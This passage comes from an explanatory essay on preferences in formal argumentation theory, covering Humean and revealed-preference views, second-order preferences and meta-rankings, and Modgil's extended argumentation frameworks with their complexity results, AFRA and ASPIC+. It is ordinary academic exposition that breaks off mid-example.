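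A Humean can accept that desires conflict and that Trevor reasoned his way to the plane, since his preference follows from a desire for speed and a look at the timetable. But a Humean will reject Searle's claim that reasoning typically produces the ordering, and will say that Trevor already cared more about speed than comfort and only found this out by deliberating. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) defends a precise version of this view, on which reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if a desire is among its premises.

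Searle's own reply is that some reasons do not depend on desires. The course notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses* give his example of a customer who orders a beer, drinks it, and then announces that he can find no desire to pay. Searle thinks the customer created a reason to pay by ordering the beer, whatever he now wants. *Rational action entails rational desire* (2003) rejects Searle's arguments for such reasons and proposes to build a theory of rational action on the concept of rational desire instead. Even if Searle is right, having a reason to pay does not determine how the customer should rank paying against his other obligations.

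A better reply is that the Humean condition permits a lot of argument about values. Take the judge's claim that people can replace property but not a life. By itself it is a statement of fact. But most people who rank property first also want to avoid losses that nobody can make good, and for them the statement together with that desire is a reason to change the ordering, even by Sinhababu's standard. So the Humean view limits whom a preference argument can move, and it becomes a serious obstacle only when the parties share no concern that the argument could start from. (Whether every chain of such reasons must end in a desire that has no further support is a separate problem, the regress of reasons.)

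It also makes little practical difference whether deliberation creates an ordering or uncovers one. If Trevor does not know how he ranks speed and comfort until he thinks about the trip, nobody can enter his ordering into a framework beforehand.

### Is an ordering only a consistency condition?

Decision theorists can object to a different step. They use complete orderings all the time, but many do not suppose that people consult an ordering before they choose. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* sets a weak formal requirement for rationality. All six ways to rank timocracy, oligarchy and democracy from best to worst without ties count as rational, because in each the preferences are transitive and never run in both directions between the same two options. The requirement does not describe how anyone arrived at a ranking.

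The theory of revealed preference goes further and defines preference by choice. In Sen's (1977) account in *Rational Fools*, a person who takes one thing and rejects another has "revealed" a preference for the first, and she is rational if some ordering accounts for all her choices. On this view the ordering summarizes her choices, however she came to make them, so Searle is attacking a claim that the theory does not make. His argument does apply to the view of economists in the 1930s, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still took preferences to be real mental evaluations.

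Value-based frameworks cannot use this defence. They need Katie's ordering to calculate which arguments she should accept, and a summary of her choices is no help to her before she has chosen. Sen also objects that people have evidence about preferences besides choices, and that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

It is also strange to demand consistency of people who are still hearing arguments. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) treats the set of arguments that a reasoner accepts as a choice among all the sets available, and so derives preferences from the attack graph. In the insulin case, a reasoner who has no value ordering and has heard only p1 and l accepts {p1}. When someone adds p2, the three arguments form a ring of attacks and the reasoner accepts nothing, although {p1} and the empty set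 are both still available. An observer who saw only these choices would conclude that the reasoner first preferred {p1} to the empty set and then the reverse. The same paper proves that, in preference-based frameworks, adding explicit preferences does not guarantee that such reversals will stop. Revealed-preference theorists would have to say that the reasoner either is inconsistent or has changed preferences, and Sen remarks that the lapse of time makes it hard to tell which. But the reasoner may be right to choose differently after hearing a new argument.

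Searle also attacks the decision-theoretic model more directly. He says that no odds should persuade anyone to bet their child's life against winning a small coin, whereas standard decision theory implies that some odds should. This challenges a different axiom, *continuity*, which requires that any gain be worth a small enough risk of losing something more valuable. A parent who compares prospects by the danger to the child, and uses the money only to break ties, has a complete and consistent ordering and never takes the bet.

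### Preferences about preferences

The diner's wish to care less about money is a preference about her own preferences. The best-known account of such attitudes is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. In the more specific case of a *second-order volition*, the person wants a particular desire to move her to act. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with Frankfurt's two addicts, who both want to take a drug and also want not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire, while the "wanton" addict has no preference between them.

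Frankfurt's account explains what it means for a person to take sides in her own conflicts. The strength of her desires cannot explain this, because the unwilling addict may well take the drug despite siding against it. But the account gives her no reason to take one side rather than the other. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is just another desire in the conflict, with no special authority to settle it. The diner's wish would have the same problem in an argument graph because, like the judge's preference argument, it could not make an attack fail.

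Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" appeared three years after Frankfurt's paper, in The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974), a double issue. Jeffrey takes the things people rank to be propositions. "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition, so a person can rank that too. A reluctant smoker then has two preferences:

- smoking > abstaining
- (abstaining > smoking) > (smoking > abstaining)

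The smoker's two preferences do not contradict each other, because one compares two actions and the other compares two states of the smoker. The notation can express such preferences exactly and nest them to any depth, but it does not show what justifies them. The smoker might prefer to prefer abstaining only because someone has offered her money to lose the taste for cigarettes.

*Preference over preferences*, a paper in economic theory, defines "preferring a preference" differently, as preferring to *behave* as if one had the preference. If the diner wants only to behave as if she cared less about money, she can book a table tonight, but that may not be enough if she wants to care less about it.

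Sen's proposal concerns whole orderings. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists expect a single ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. These differ when she acts from what Sen calls commitment, for instance when she opposes an injustice that does not make her own life any worse. *Rational Fools* therefore replaces the single ranking with a richer structure that includes *meta-rankings*, which are rankings of rankings. (In more recent work, Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, looks for versions of the revealed-preference axiom that are compatible with Sen's critique.)

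A meta-ranking is more informative than a wish for one better ordering. Three values have six complete orderings, which can be ranked in 720 ways. Someone who thinks life should come first, then property, then comfort can add that swapping property and comfort would be a small fault, but putting comfort above life would be a terrible one. Sen uses meta-rankings to express moral judgements about orderings. A meta-ranking records those judgements, but the reasons for them have to come from the morality in question. Two people with opposite meta-rankings are in much the same position as Trevor and Katie.

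Aurel Kolnai and Henry Richardson come closer to supplying reasons, because they describe how people deliberate about ends. Aristotle said that we deliberate about means, not ends. Kolnai replied in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962) that the two are hard to separate, since different means to one end affect a person's other ends differently. Someone choosing between the plane and the train is also deciding how much speed, comfort and money matter on that occasion. This resembles Searle's account of the flight to Paris and suggests how someone could reason about values without making them the topic, but it doesn't provide a test for whether she has weighed them well.

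Richardson does propose a test in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). People often hold their ends vaguely, and they can resolve a conflict by making an end more specific, provided the new version fits better with the rest of what they care about. Carla might start with the principle that nobody may take her property without asking. After hearing Hal's story, she might refine it to let people take what they need to survive if she does not need it herself and they replace it later. Her reason is that the refined principle still protects what she wanted from property, and also fits her belief that nobody should die for lack of something she can spare.

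Carla has changed what she means by respecting property, without ranking life above property or property above life. Under the new meaning, taking the insulin on those terms does not infringe her right, so p1 is no longer a good argument. In a value-based framework, this would change the arguments and attacks but not the value ordering. Some reasoning about values therefore produces no ordering, and a formal system that represented only arguments for and against orderings would leave it out.

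## Arguments that attack attacks

The judge in Hal's case ranked life above property because people can replace property but not a life. A value-based framework cannot represent this reason, because its arguments can attack only other arguments. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (Modgil, 2009) removes this restriction with *extended argumentation frameworks*, in which an argument can also attack an attack. The judge's reason can then attack p1's attack on l without attacking p1 itself, so Carla's right to her property remains a good point but does not decide the case.

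### The weather dispute

The standard example is a quarrel between two people about the weather in London. It has five arguments, in this order:

- a: today will be dry, because the BBC forecasts sunshine.
- b: today will be wet, because CNN forecasts rain.
- c: the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN.
- d: statistics show that CNN is more accurate than the BBC.
- e: a comparison based on statistics is more rational than one based on instincts about who is trustworthy.

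The table follows the accepted sets as the quarrel goes on.

| New argument | New attacks | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | {a} |
| b | a and b attack each other | {a} and {b} |
| c | c attacks b's attack on a | {a, c} |
| d | d attacks a's attack on b; c and d attack each other | {a, c} and {b, d} |
| e | e attacks c's attack on d | {e, d, b} |

Argument c is a preference argument because it gives a reason for ranking a above b. It stops b's attack on a from succeeding, which leaves a's attack on b as the only defeat. It does not attack b itself, because CNN does forecast rain. Argument d gives a reason for ranking b above a, so it stops a's attack on b. Because c and d make contradictory claims about which forecast is stronger, they attack each other, and the conflict is unresolved again. Argument e ranks d above c, so d defeats c. Then b's attack on a succeeds while d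 still blocks a's attack on b, so the forecast of rain prevails.

In a preference-based framework, someone would have to rank b above a beforehand. Here that ranking depends on d, which the other speaker can dispute like any other argument.

### Defeat, conflict and reinstatement

An extended argumentation framework is a triple (A, R, D). As in Dung's frameworks, A is a set of arguments and R is the set of attacks between them. D is a set of pairs (z, (x, y)), in which z attacks x's attack on y. One can read z as an argument that y is stronger than x.

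The framework must obey the rule that if z attacks x's attack on y, and w attacks y's attack on x, then z and w attack each other. They express contrary preferences, so a reasoner should not accept both. If c and d did not attack each other, and nobody had offered e, a reasoner could accept both c and d, and then neither a nor b would defeat the other. The set {a, c, d} would defend b, but b could not join it because a and b contradict each other.

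Whether an attack succeeds now depends on which preference arguments the reasoner accepts. Relative to a set S, x *defeats* y if x attacks y and no z in S attacks that attack, that is, no z in S has (z, (x, y)) in D. Relative to the empty set, a and b defeat each other, but relative to {d}, a does not defeat b. (Both of Modgil and Bench-Capon's technical reports print S instead of D as the last symbol of this definition, which is a misprint.)

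A set S is conflict-free if, whenever one member x attacks another member y, y does not attack x and some member of S attacks x's attack on y. Two arguments that attack each other can therefore never belong to the same conflict-free set. If only one attacks the other, they can both belong if the set also contains an argument against that attack. For example, the diner can accept that she should go to the restaurant and that it is expensive if she also accepts an argument that good food matters more to her than the money. The problem with the violin remains under this definition, however, because a reasoner who accepts that experts are more reliable can still accept both the expert's argument and the child's.

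Dung's definition of acceptability, on which S defends x if S attacks every attacker of x, cannot be adapted just by replacing "attacks" with "defeats relative to S". That would break what Dung called the *fundamental lemma*: if an admissible set defends an argument, adding that argument gives another admissible set. The set {a, c} in the finished weather dispute shows why. Argument d defeats c, but relative to {a, c}, c also defeats d, because e is not in the set. So {a, c} would defend both its members and count as admissible. It would also defend e, which has no attackers, but adding e would stop c's attack on d and leave c without a defence.

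Modgil therefore requires that the defeats used in a defence be defended too. A *reinstatement set* for a defeat of y by z, relative to S, is a set of defeats that meets three conditions:

- It contains z's defeat of y.
- Every defeat in it is by a member of S.
- If some argument attacks an attack on which one of these defeats rests, the set also contains a defeat of that argument.

An argument x is then *acceptable* with respect to S if, for every y that defeats x relative to S, some member of S defeats y and that defeat has a reinstatement set. The set {a, c} is not admissible because a reinstatement set for c's defeat of d would have to include a defeat of e, and there is none.

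Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2011), in *AFRA*, add an argument f to the dispute. It is that the BBC has changed its forecasting model and no information about the new one is available, so the statistics are no longer better than personal opinion. If we assume for now that f attacks e, then c's defeat of d and f's defeat of e together form a reinstatement set, {a, c, f} is admissible, and the dispute between {a, c, f} and {b, d, f} is unresolved again.

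Under the same definitions, the judge's reply in the insulin case is an argument j that attacks p1's attack on l. Nothing attacks j, so a reasoner can accept it at once. Then nothing defeats l, and l defeats p2, so p1 survives as well. The result is {j, l, p1}, which is the life-first audience's extension plus j, the reason for it.

Carla's lawyer can now respond with k, the argument that being able to replace something does not make it matter less, which attacks j. The reasoner accepts k and rejects j, so the ring of three attacks is complete again and the only preferred extension is {k}. The lawyer has removed a reason for putting life first without giving one for putting property first, so the framework no longer supports even l, which both orderings would have supported.

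### Which of Dung's results survive

The fundamental lemma holds for extended frameworks. Modgil and Bench-Capon also report that every admissible set is part of some preferred extension, so every extended framework has at least one. But in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon list four familiar properties of Dung's frameworks that can fail in extended frameworks.

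A graph from Gabbay (2009), in *Semantics for Higher Level Attacks in Extended Argumentation Frames*, is enough to see how. A trial can supply the content:

- t: the accused is guilty, because he has no alibi.
- g: Gina says that the accused was with her, and that Hugo is more honest than Ned.
- h: Hugo says that Gina is more honest than Mary.
- m: Mary says that Gina is lying.
- n: Ned says that Hugo is lying.

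Here g attacks t, m attacks g, and n attacks h. Gina and Hugo also vouch for each other, so g attacks n's attack on h, and h attacks m's attack on g.

Nothing attacks m or n. Relative to {m, n}, m defeats g and n defeats h. These two defeats form a reinstatement set because h attacks m's attack on g, but n defeats h, and g attacks n's attack on h, but m defeats g. So {m, n} defends t. The set {m, n, g, h} is also admissible, but it does not defend t. Once a reasoner accepts both Gina's and Hugo's testimony, neither Mary's attack nor Ned's succeeds, and g defeats t.

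In Dung's frameworks, a set defends every argument that any of its subsets defends. The *characteristic function* F, which takes a set to all the arguments it defends, is therefore *monotonic*. This guarantees that F has a smallest fixed point, which is the grounded extension. In extended frameworks, F is not always monotonic, as the case of t showed, and it may have no smallest fixed point. Modgil therefore defines the grounded extension as the result of starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. The sets in this sequence never lose a member. In the trial, the sequence is ∅, {m, n}, {m, n, t}.

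The preferred extensions are {m, n, t} and {m, n, g, h}, so the grounded extension is not part of every preferred extension. If we leave t out of the graph, {m, n} defeats every argument outside it and is therefore stable, but not preferred, because {m, n, g, h} is a larger admissible set. Modgil's 2009 paper had claimed that stable extensions are always preferred, and Dunne and colleagues thank Dung for pointing out the mistake. Finally, {m, g} is not conflict-free but the larger set {m, g, h} is, whereas in Dung's frameworks adding arguments to a set never removes a conflict.

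The result for the grounded extension is the most troubling. People use grounded semantics because it is cautious, but here it finds the accused guilty while a preferred extension rejects the case against him. Gabbay reports that Hanh, Dung and Thang disagree with Modgil about this graph and do not accept {m, n, t} as an extension. On their account, a defence has to be inductive, which means that it must be possible to build it up in steps. The defence of t is circular, since Mary's attack succeeds only if Ned's does, and Ned's succeeds only if Mary's does. Their objection seems right, at least for a semantics that is meant to be cautious. (An argument can even attack an attack on itself, which causes similar trouble.)

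### Three levels for a value ordering

One way to avoid such circles is to arrange the arguments in levels. An extended framework is *hierarchical* if one can divide its arguments into levels 1 to n so that:

- arguments attack only arguments on their own level;
- an attack on an attack always comes from the level directly above.

Nothing attacks the attacks between arguments on the top level. In the weather dispute, a and b are on level 1, c and d on level 2, and e on level 3. The trial can't be arranged this way, because g would have to be one level above h and h one level above g. Baroni and colleagues note that F is monotonic in hierarchical frameworks and in frameworks where only mutual attacks can be attacked. In both cases, every preferred extension again contains the grounded extension.

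Modgil and Bench-Capon use three levels to encode a value-based framework together with an audience.

1. Level 1 contains the original arguments and their attacks.
2. Level 2 contains a preference argument "v > w" for every ordered pair of different values. It attacks every level-1 attack by an argument promoting w on an argument promoting v. "v > w" and "w > v" attack each other.
3. Level 3 contains an argument for the audience. If the audience ranks v above w, this argument attacks the attack by "w > v" on "v > w".

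In the insulin case, level 2 contains "life > property", which attacks p1's attack on l, and "property > life", which attacks l's attack on p2. If the audience puts life first, its argument ensures that "life > property" defeats "property > life", and the single preferred extension consists of the audience argument, "life > property", l and p1. If the audience puts property first, the extension consists of its argument, "property > life", l and p2. In both cases the level-1 arguments are those accepted in the value-based framework.

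Level 3 can also contain several audiences at once. Any two different orderings disagree about at least one pair of values, so their arguments attack each other by the rule on contrary preferences. If every possible audience is present and there is no single-value cycle, each audience gives one preferred extension. An argument is then objectively acceptable in the value-based framework exactly when it is sceptically justified in the extended one, and subjectively acceptable exactly when it is credulously justified. Both kinds of acceptability can therefore be checked in a single graph using the usual notions of justification, without comparing audiences separately.

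With n values there are n(n − 1) preference arguments and n! possible audiences. Five values therefore give 20 preference arguments and 120 audiences, with 120 × 119 = 14,280 attacks between the audiences. Modgil and Bench-Capon consider 20 preference arguments an acceptable number, but think that including every audience is impractical for even a moderately large number of values. A dispute between a few people needs only the audiences they represent.

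Without level 3, people could argue about values pair by pair, but their conclusions might not form an ordering. Five values form ten pairs, and if each pair can go either way, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, of which only 120 are orderings. The other 904 contain a cycle, such as "life > property", "property > comfort" and "comfort > life". These three preference arguments don't attack one another, so an extension can contain all of them. An audience argument prevents this because it orders all the values at once. If people argue about two values at a time instead, someone has to check that their conclusions are consistent.

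The encoding also allows further arguments. Carla's lawyer could attack "life > property" directly on level 2. Modgil and Bench-Capon mention a fourth level, where people would argue about which audience to prefer. They would be ranking value orderings, as in Sen's meta-rankings, except that each comparison would be the conclusion of an argument that other arguments could attack. A fourth level only postpones the problem of choosing between arguments, because nothing in the framework ranks two top-level arguments that attack each other.

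A preference argument can be general or specific. "Life > property" cancels every attack by a property argument on a life argument, while the judge's j cancels only p1's attack on l. The judge could therefore accept j and still let property prevail over life in another dispute, such as one about how much a city should spend on safer roads. Specific preference arguments fit Searle's view that people work out preferences in a context, but they also make it easier to treat similar cases differently without noticing.

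*Representing Pure Nash Equilibria in Argumentation* (2020) follows the same pattern for games such as the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting together but can each settle for less alone. Arguments about the game are on the lowest level. Preference arguments attack the attacks between those arguments, and valuation arguments attack the attacks between preference arguments.

Justifying a preference sometimes takes more than one argument. For example, the claims that the BBC uses more weather stations and that more stations give better forecasts support ranking a above b only when taken together. *Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework (Preliminary Report)* (2016) describes a later version of Modgil's frameworks in which a set of arguments can jointly attack an attack. This version also has a subclass arranged in levels.

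### What the extra attacks cost

Dunne and colleagues prove that reinstatement sets can be computed efficiently, even though a defence can involve a long chain of defeats. A program can decide whether a set defends an argument in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the framework. The table compares the two kinds of framework. Problems marked Π₂ᵖ-complete are probably harder than NP-complete ones, since even a machine that could answer any NP question instantly would probably need a long search to solve them.

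| Question | Dung's frameworks | Extended frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Does S defend x? | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is S admissible? | polynomial | polynomial |
| What is the grounded extension? | polynomial | polynomial |
| Does some admissible set contain x? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is S a preferred extension? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do all preferred extensions contain x? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
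| Do all preferred extensions contain the grounded one? | always | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are all stable extensions preferred? | always | coNP-complete |
| Can one enlarge S to a conflict-free set? | only if S is conflict-free | NP-complete |

Arguing about preferences does not make the standard questions harder in this sense. The last three rows are different, because their questions are trivial for Dung's frameworks. Dunne and colleagues showed only that the question about the grounded extension is coNP-hard. Dvořák, Gaggl and colleagues later found its exact complexity in *Reduction-Based Approaches to Implement Modgil’s Extended Argumentation Frameworks*.

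The result in the last row surprised Dunne and colleagues, since the corresponding question about value-based frameworks, whether some audience makes it possible, has a fast method. Their proof starts from a standard hard problem, *satisfiability*. Given a formula such as "(A or B) and (not-A or C)", the problem is to choose true or false for each letter so that the whole formula is true. They turn the formula into a framework as follows:

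1. There is one argument for the formula, one for each bracket, and one for each letter and each negated letter.
2. Each bracket attacks the formula, and each letter and its negation attack each other.
3. Each letter or negated letter attacks the attacks on the formula by the brackets in which it occurs.

For the formula and all its brackets to be accepted together, every bracket's attack must be cancelled. This requires choosing at least one letter or negated letter from each bracket, without choosing both a letter and its negation, which is the same as making the formula true. So in a dispute, it can be hard to find out whether any consistent set of preference arguments would reconcile a given set of positions.

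Dvořák and colleagues also simplify the definition of acceptability. The union of two reinstatement sets relative to S is also a reinstatement set relative to S, so there is a single largest one, and a program needs to compute only that. It starts with all the defeats by members of S. It then repeatedly deletes any defeat whose underlying attack is attacked by an argument that no remaining defeat targets, until nothing changes. For {a, c} in the finished weather dispute, it starts with a's defeat of b and c's defeat of d. It deletes c's defeat of d, because e attacks that attack and nothing defeats e. Then it deletes a's defeat of b, because d attacks that attack and no remaining defeat targets d. No defeats are left, so c has no defence against d.

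Dvořák and colleagues use this procedure to translate extended frameworks into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy the given rules. Their web tool, GERD, computes the extensions under all the semantics discussed here. They also translate admissible sets into propositional logic, so that ordinary satisfiability solvers could find them.

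They also prove that extended frameworks can have collections of extensions that no framework of Dung's has. Suppose one of Dung's frameworks had the stable extensions {x, y}, {x, u, z} and {y, v, z}. Then x or y would have to attack z, because a stable extension attacks every argument outside it. But neither can, because x and z occur together in the second extension, and y and z in the third. An extended framework can have exactly these stable extensions, because whether an attack succeeds can vary from one set to another. One can still rewrite extended frameworks as ordinary ones, but only by adding arguments.

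### Attacks on attacks on attacks

Baroni and colleagues disagree with the treatment of the weather dispute above, in which f attacked e. Someone who points out that the BBC has a new forecasting model can agree that statistics are generally a better basis than instinct, but deny that this principle settles today's question. So f should attack e's attack on c's attack on d. Modgil's frameworks don't allow this, because D contains only attacks on attacks between arguments.

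Baroni and colleagues therefore define an *argumentation framework with recursive attacks* (AFRA), in which an attack can target any argument or any other attack, to any depth. With f in its new place, a reasoner can accept both e and f. The choice between the two forecasts remains as open as it was when f attacked e, but the speakers can still rely on e tomorrow.

An extension of an AFRA contains attacks as well as arguments. An attack defeats its target and every attack that comes from that target. With this definition of defeat, Dung's definitions of conflict-free, acceptable and admissible sets apply almost unchanged, and reinstatement sets are unnecessary. F is monotonic, and every preferred extension contains the grounded one. In the trial, the grounded extension contains m and n but not t, since neither Mary's attack nor Ned's can succeed without the other. Modgil's definition failed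 to give this cautious result.

An AFRA also drops the rule that contrary preference arguments attack each other. Both attacks between a and b might fail for a reason unrelated to strength, for example because the BBC's forecast was for the morning and CNN's was for the evening. A reasoner could then accept both forecasts, which Modgil's definition of conflict-freeness rules out. The rule is useful for preferences, though, so anyone who models them in an AFRA has to add the attacks between contrary preferences by hand.

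It is less clear that disputes about preferences need unlimited recursion. The main example in *AFRA* is Bob, who has to choose between cheap holidays in Gstaad and Cuba. He likes skiing, which favours Gstaad, but it has not snowed there for a month. Baroni and colleagues represent the lack of snow as an attack on the attack that comes from Bob's liking for skiing. A reviewer pointed out that one could instead use that liking to derive a separate argument that Gstaad is preferable to Cuba, and let the lack of snow attack this argument. The weather example can be treated the same way, with e supporting the more specific claim that d is stronger than c today, and f attacking that claim. Baroni and colleagues agree that the choice is a matter of modelling and do not claim that recursive attacks are strictly necessary.

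In all these systems, an attack either succeeds or fails. *Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks* (2024) proposes the first *gradual* semantics for frameworks whose attacks can themselves be attacked. It gives every argument a degree of acceptance and every attack a degree of seriousness. A preference argument could then weaken an attack without cancelling it, which seems closer to what people mean when they say one source is somewhat more reliable than another.

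Gabbay introduced attacks of any level in 2005, before Modgil's paper, and also let an attack itself attack something. In one of his examples, Professor Smith denies being envious of Professor Jones but attacks Jones's theories at every opportunity. The fact that Smith keeps making these criticisms counts against the denial, rather than any particular criticism. In Gabbay's labelling, an argument or attack is out if some attacker is in and the attack from it is also in, so both must be in for the attack to have an effect.

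Gabbay also argues that an attack on an attack need not express a preference. In one example, a university refuses a student her degree because she has no mark in logic. She replies that she had enough points to pass even with a zero. The university answers that its rules require every student to take the exam. This answer denies that her points are relevant, without disputing them or ranking one argument above another, so Gabbay represents it as an attack on the student's attack. The student then objects that it is unfair to apply the rule when someone's whole future is at stake, which attacks the university's attack.

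Gabbay records that Dung disagreed with this analysis. Dung thought that the missing mark is an argument against awarding the degree only if a rule makes the exam compulsory, so the rule belongs to the university's first argument. The student's point about her marks and the university's argument then attack each other, and her plea of unfairness attacks the university's argument directly. On this reading, the dispute needs no attacks on attacks. Whether Gabbay or Dung is right depends on what the university's first argument assumes, and a graph that leaves out the premises of its arguments cannot show this.

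## Preferences over rules, and preferences that hold only under conditions

An attack graph doesn't show what its arguments assume or why one ranks above another. Judges usually rank laws, not whole arguments, so an argument's strength depends on which laws it uses. According to *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), people in many applications first define preferences among formulas or rules and then *lift* them to arguments. *Structured argumentation* builds arguments from explicit premises and rules, so it can show how the lifting works and when a careless method makes a reasoner accept contradictory conclusions.

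### Two laws and two principles

Some logics let a reasoner derive the ranking of rules as well as use it. Brewka, in *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, illustrates this with a woman who holds a ship as security for a debt. She wants to know whether her interest in the ship is *perfected*, which roughly means that it holds against other creditors. Four rules bear on the question, and all of them allow exceptions:

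- UCC: under the Uniform Commercial Code, possession of the goods perfects the interest.
- SMA: under the Ship Mortgage Act, an interest in a ship is not perfected unless someone has filed a financing statement, and nobody has.
- *Lex Posterior*: a newer law takes precedence over an older one. The UCC is newer.
- *Lex Superior*: a law with higher authority takes precedence over one with lower authority. The SMA is federal law and the UCC is state law.

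The two laws give opposite answers, and the two principles give opposite priorities between the laws. From these rules Brewka's system derives nothing beyond the facts of the case. Brewka then adds a further piece of information, that *Lex Superior* takes precedence over *Lex Posterior* here. The system now reaches an answer in three rounds:

1. It derives the facts and the added priority between the principles.
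2. *Lex Superior* now prevails, so the SMA takes precedence over the UCC.
3. The SMA now prevails, so the interest is not perfected.

In Brewka's method, every rule that can conflict with another has a name, and "takes precedence over" is part of the language. A rule can therefore have a priority as its conclusion, and that rule can have conditions and conflict with other rules. If two rules each give the other precedence, the method draws no conclusion from either. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of rules. To keep the running time that low, the method examines one rule at a time, so it can miss conclusions that require two preferred rules to outweigh two others together.

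Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor built a similar treatment of priorities into an argumentation system, which they published in full in 1997. Brewka reports that they credited his unpublished ideas. In *On Structured Argumentation with Conditional Preferences*, Dung, Thang and Son (2019) call Prakken and Sartor's system arguably the first attempt to use priorities among defeasible rules to rank arguments.

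### Inside an argument

Most later work uses ASPIC+, which *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes as a framework for specifying systems. Its users choose a logical language and two kinds of rule. Anyone who accepts the conditions of a *strict* rule must accept its conclusion. Anyone who accepts the conditions of a *defeasible* rule must accept its conclusion unless there is a good reason to reject it. Premises are either *axioms*, which cannot be attacked, or *ordinary premises*, which can. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules to them, and each smaller tree inside it is a *subargument*.

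One argument can attack another in three ways:

- It *undermines* the other by contradicting one of its ordinary premises.
- It *rebuts* the other by contradicting the conclusion of one of its defeasible rules.
- It *undercuts* the other by denying that one of its defeasible rules applies.

The standard example of an undercutter comes from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so presumably it is red, but a red light is shining on it. The light means that looking red is no longer a reason to think the object is red, though it gives no reason to think the object is some other colour. The university's reply to the student also fits this pattern, since the university accepts that she has enough points but denies that she can infer a pass from them. On this reading, the reply attacks an inference, so representing it doesn't require an attack on an attack.

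Undercutting attacks always succeed. Modgil and Prakken reason that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so a ranking that overrode it would contradict that preference. Whether rebutting and undermining attacks succeed normally depends on the ranking, except, for example, when the attack is on a premise assumed only because nobody has shown otherwise.

Representing the internal structure of arguments also lets us distinguish drawbacks from contradictions, which Dung's attack relation treats alike. The friend's objection to the restaurant becomes "it is expensive, so don't go", with "it is expensive" as a subargument. A diner who ranks good food above saving money rejects the objection but accepts the subargument. Similarly, the judge can accept that Hal infringes Carla's right without accepting that Hal must leave the insulin alone.

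### Comparing arguments where they conflict

When ASPIC+ checks whether an attack succeeds, it compares the attacker with the subargument under attack, not with the whole argument. Modgil and Prakken, in *Resolutions in Structured Argumentation*, give an abstract example in which this makes a difference. A shop can supply the content:

- The sign on the door shows that the shop is closed, so presumably its lights are off.
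- A neighbour says that today is a normal working day, and the lights are on, so presumably the shop is open.

Suppose that seeing the lights is better evidence than the sign, and the sign is better evidence than the neighbour's word. The first argument attacks the premise that the lights are on, and fails because that premise is stronger. The second attacks the premise that the shop is closed, and fails because it relies partly on the neighbour. Neither argument defeats the other, so the reasoner concludes that the shop is closed and its lights are on. A ranking of whole arguments could not make both sides of a mutual attack fail, because two arguments cannot each rank strictly above the other.

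The same comparison solves the problem with the three formulas x, "if x then y" and not-y, of which x is the most certain. The argument for not-x attacks every argument that uses x, including the one that derives y from x and "if x then y". The argument for y is only as strong as its least certain premise, so if we compare whole arguments, the two are equally strong and the argument for not-x defeats the argument for y. The argument for not-x thereby defends itself and ends up in an extension with x. If we instead compare it with x alone, its attack fails and it can no longer defend itself. The remaining preferred extensions, which contain x with either "if x then y" or not-y, are consistent.

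Modgil and Prakken give a simpler answer to the violin example. The expert's argument that the violin is expensive contains a subargument that Stradivari made it. This subargument contradicts the child's conclusion, so it attacks the child's argument, and the attack succeeds because the expert is more reliable. The example led to a contradiction only because the graph omitted this subargument.

### From a ranking of rules to a ranking of arguments

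There are several ways to turn a ranking of defeasible rules and ordinary premises into a ranking of arguments. The *last-link principle* compares the last defeasible rules that two arguments use, or their ordinary premises if neither uses a defeasible rule. The *weakest-link principle* compares all their defeasible rules and all their ordinary premises.

The last-link and weakest-link principles can give different results for the ship. Suppose a neighbour saw the woman on board, so presumably she has possession (rule N), and a clerk found no statement in the register, so presumably nobody filed one (rule K). The argument that the interest is perfected uses N and then UCC, while the argument against uses K and then SMA. SMA ranks above UCC, but the clerk was careless, so K ranks below both N and UCC. Under the last-link principle, only the two laws are compared, so the interest is not perfected.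 Under the weakest-link principle, the careless search makes the argument against perfection weaker, so the interest is perfected.

The last-link principle seems better here. The weakest-link principle requires a judge to compare a clerk's reliability with the authority of a statute, which can hardly be measured on one scale. Anyone who doubts the search can still attack the subargument that nobody filed a statement. For a chain of purely factual inferences, though, the weakest-link principle is the natural choice, because the conclusion is no more certain than the least certain step.

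How one compares sets of rules also matters. The *elitist* comparison, used above, ranks one set below another if the first contains a rule that ranks below every rule in the second. The *democratic* comparison requires every rule in the first set to rank below some rule in the second. If N and the two laws are not comparable, the democratic version of the weakest-link principle leaves the two arguments about the ship tied.

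*Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) uses another method, which ignores the rules two arguments share and looks for the lowest-ranked rule among the rest. This helps if both arguments depend on the same careless clerk, because that shared weakness would leave the elitist weakest-link comparison undecided even if one argument were better in every other respect.

### How a reasoner ends up with contradictions

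Even without preferences, a structured system can accept conclusions that cannot all be true. Caminada and Amgoud (2007) give an example in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*. John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so presumably he is married. He also often goes out late with his friends, so presumably he is a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not.

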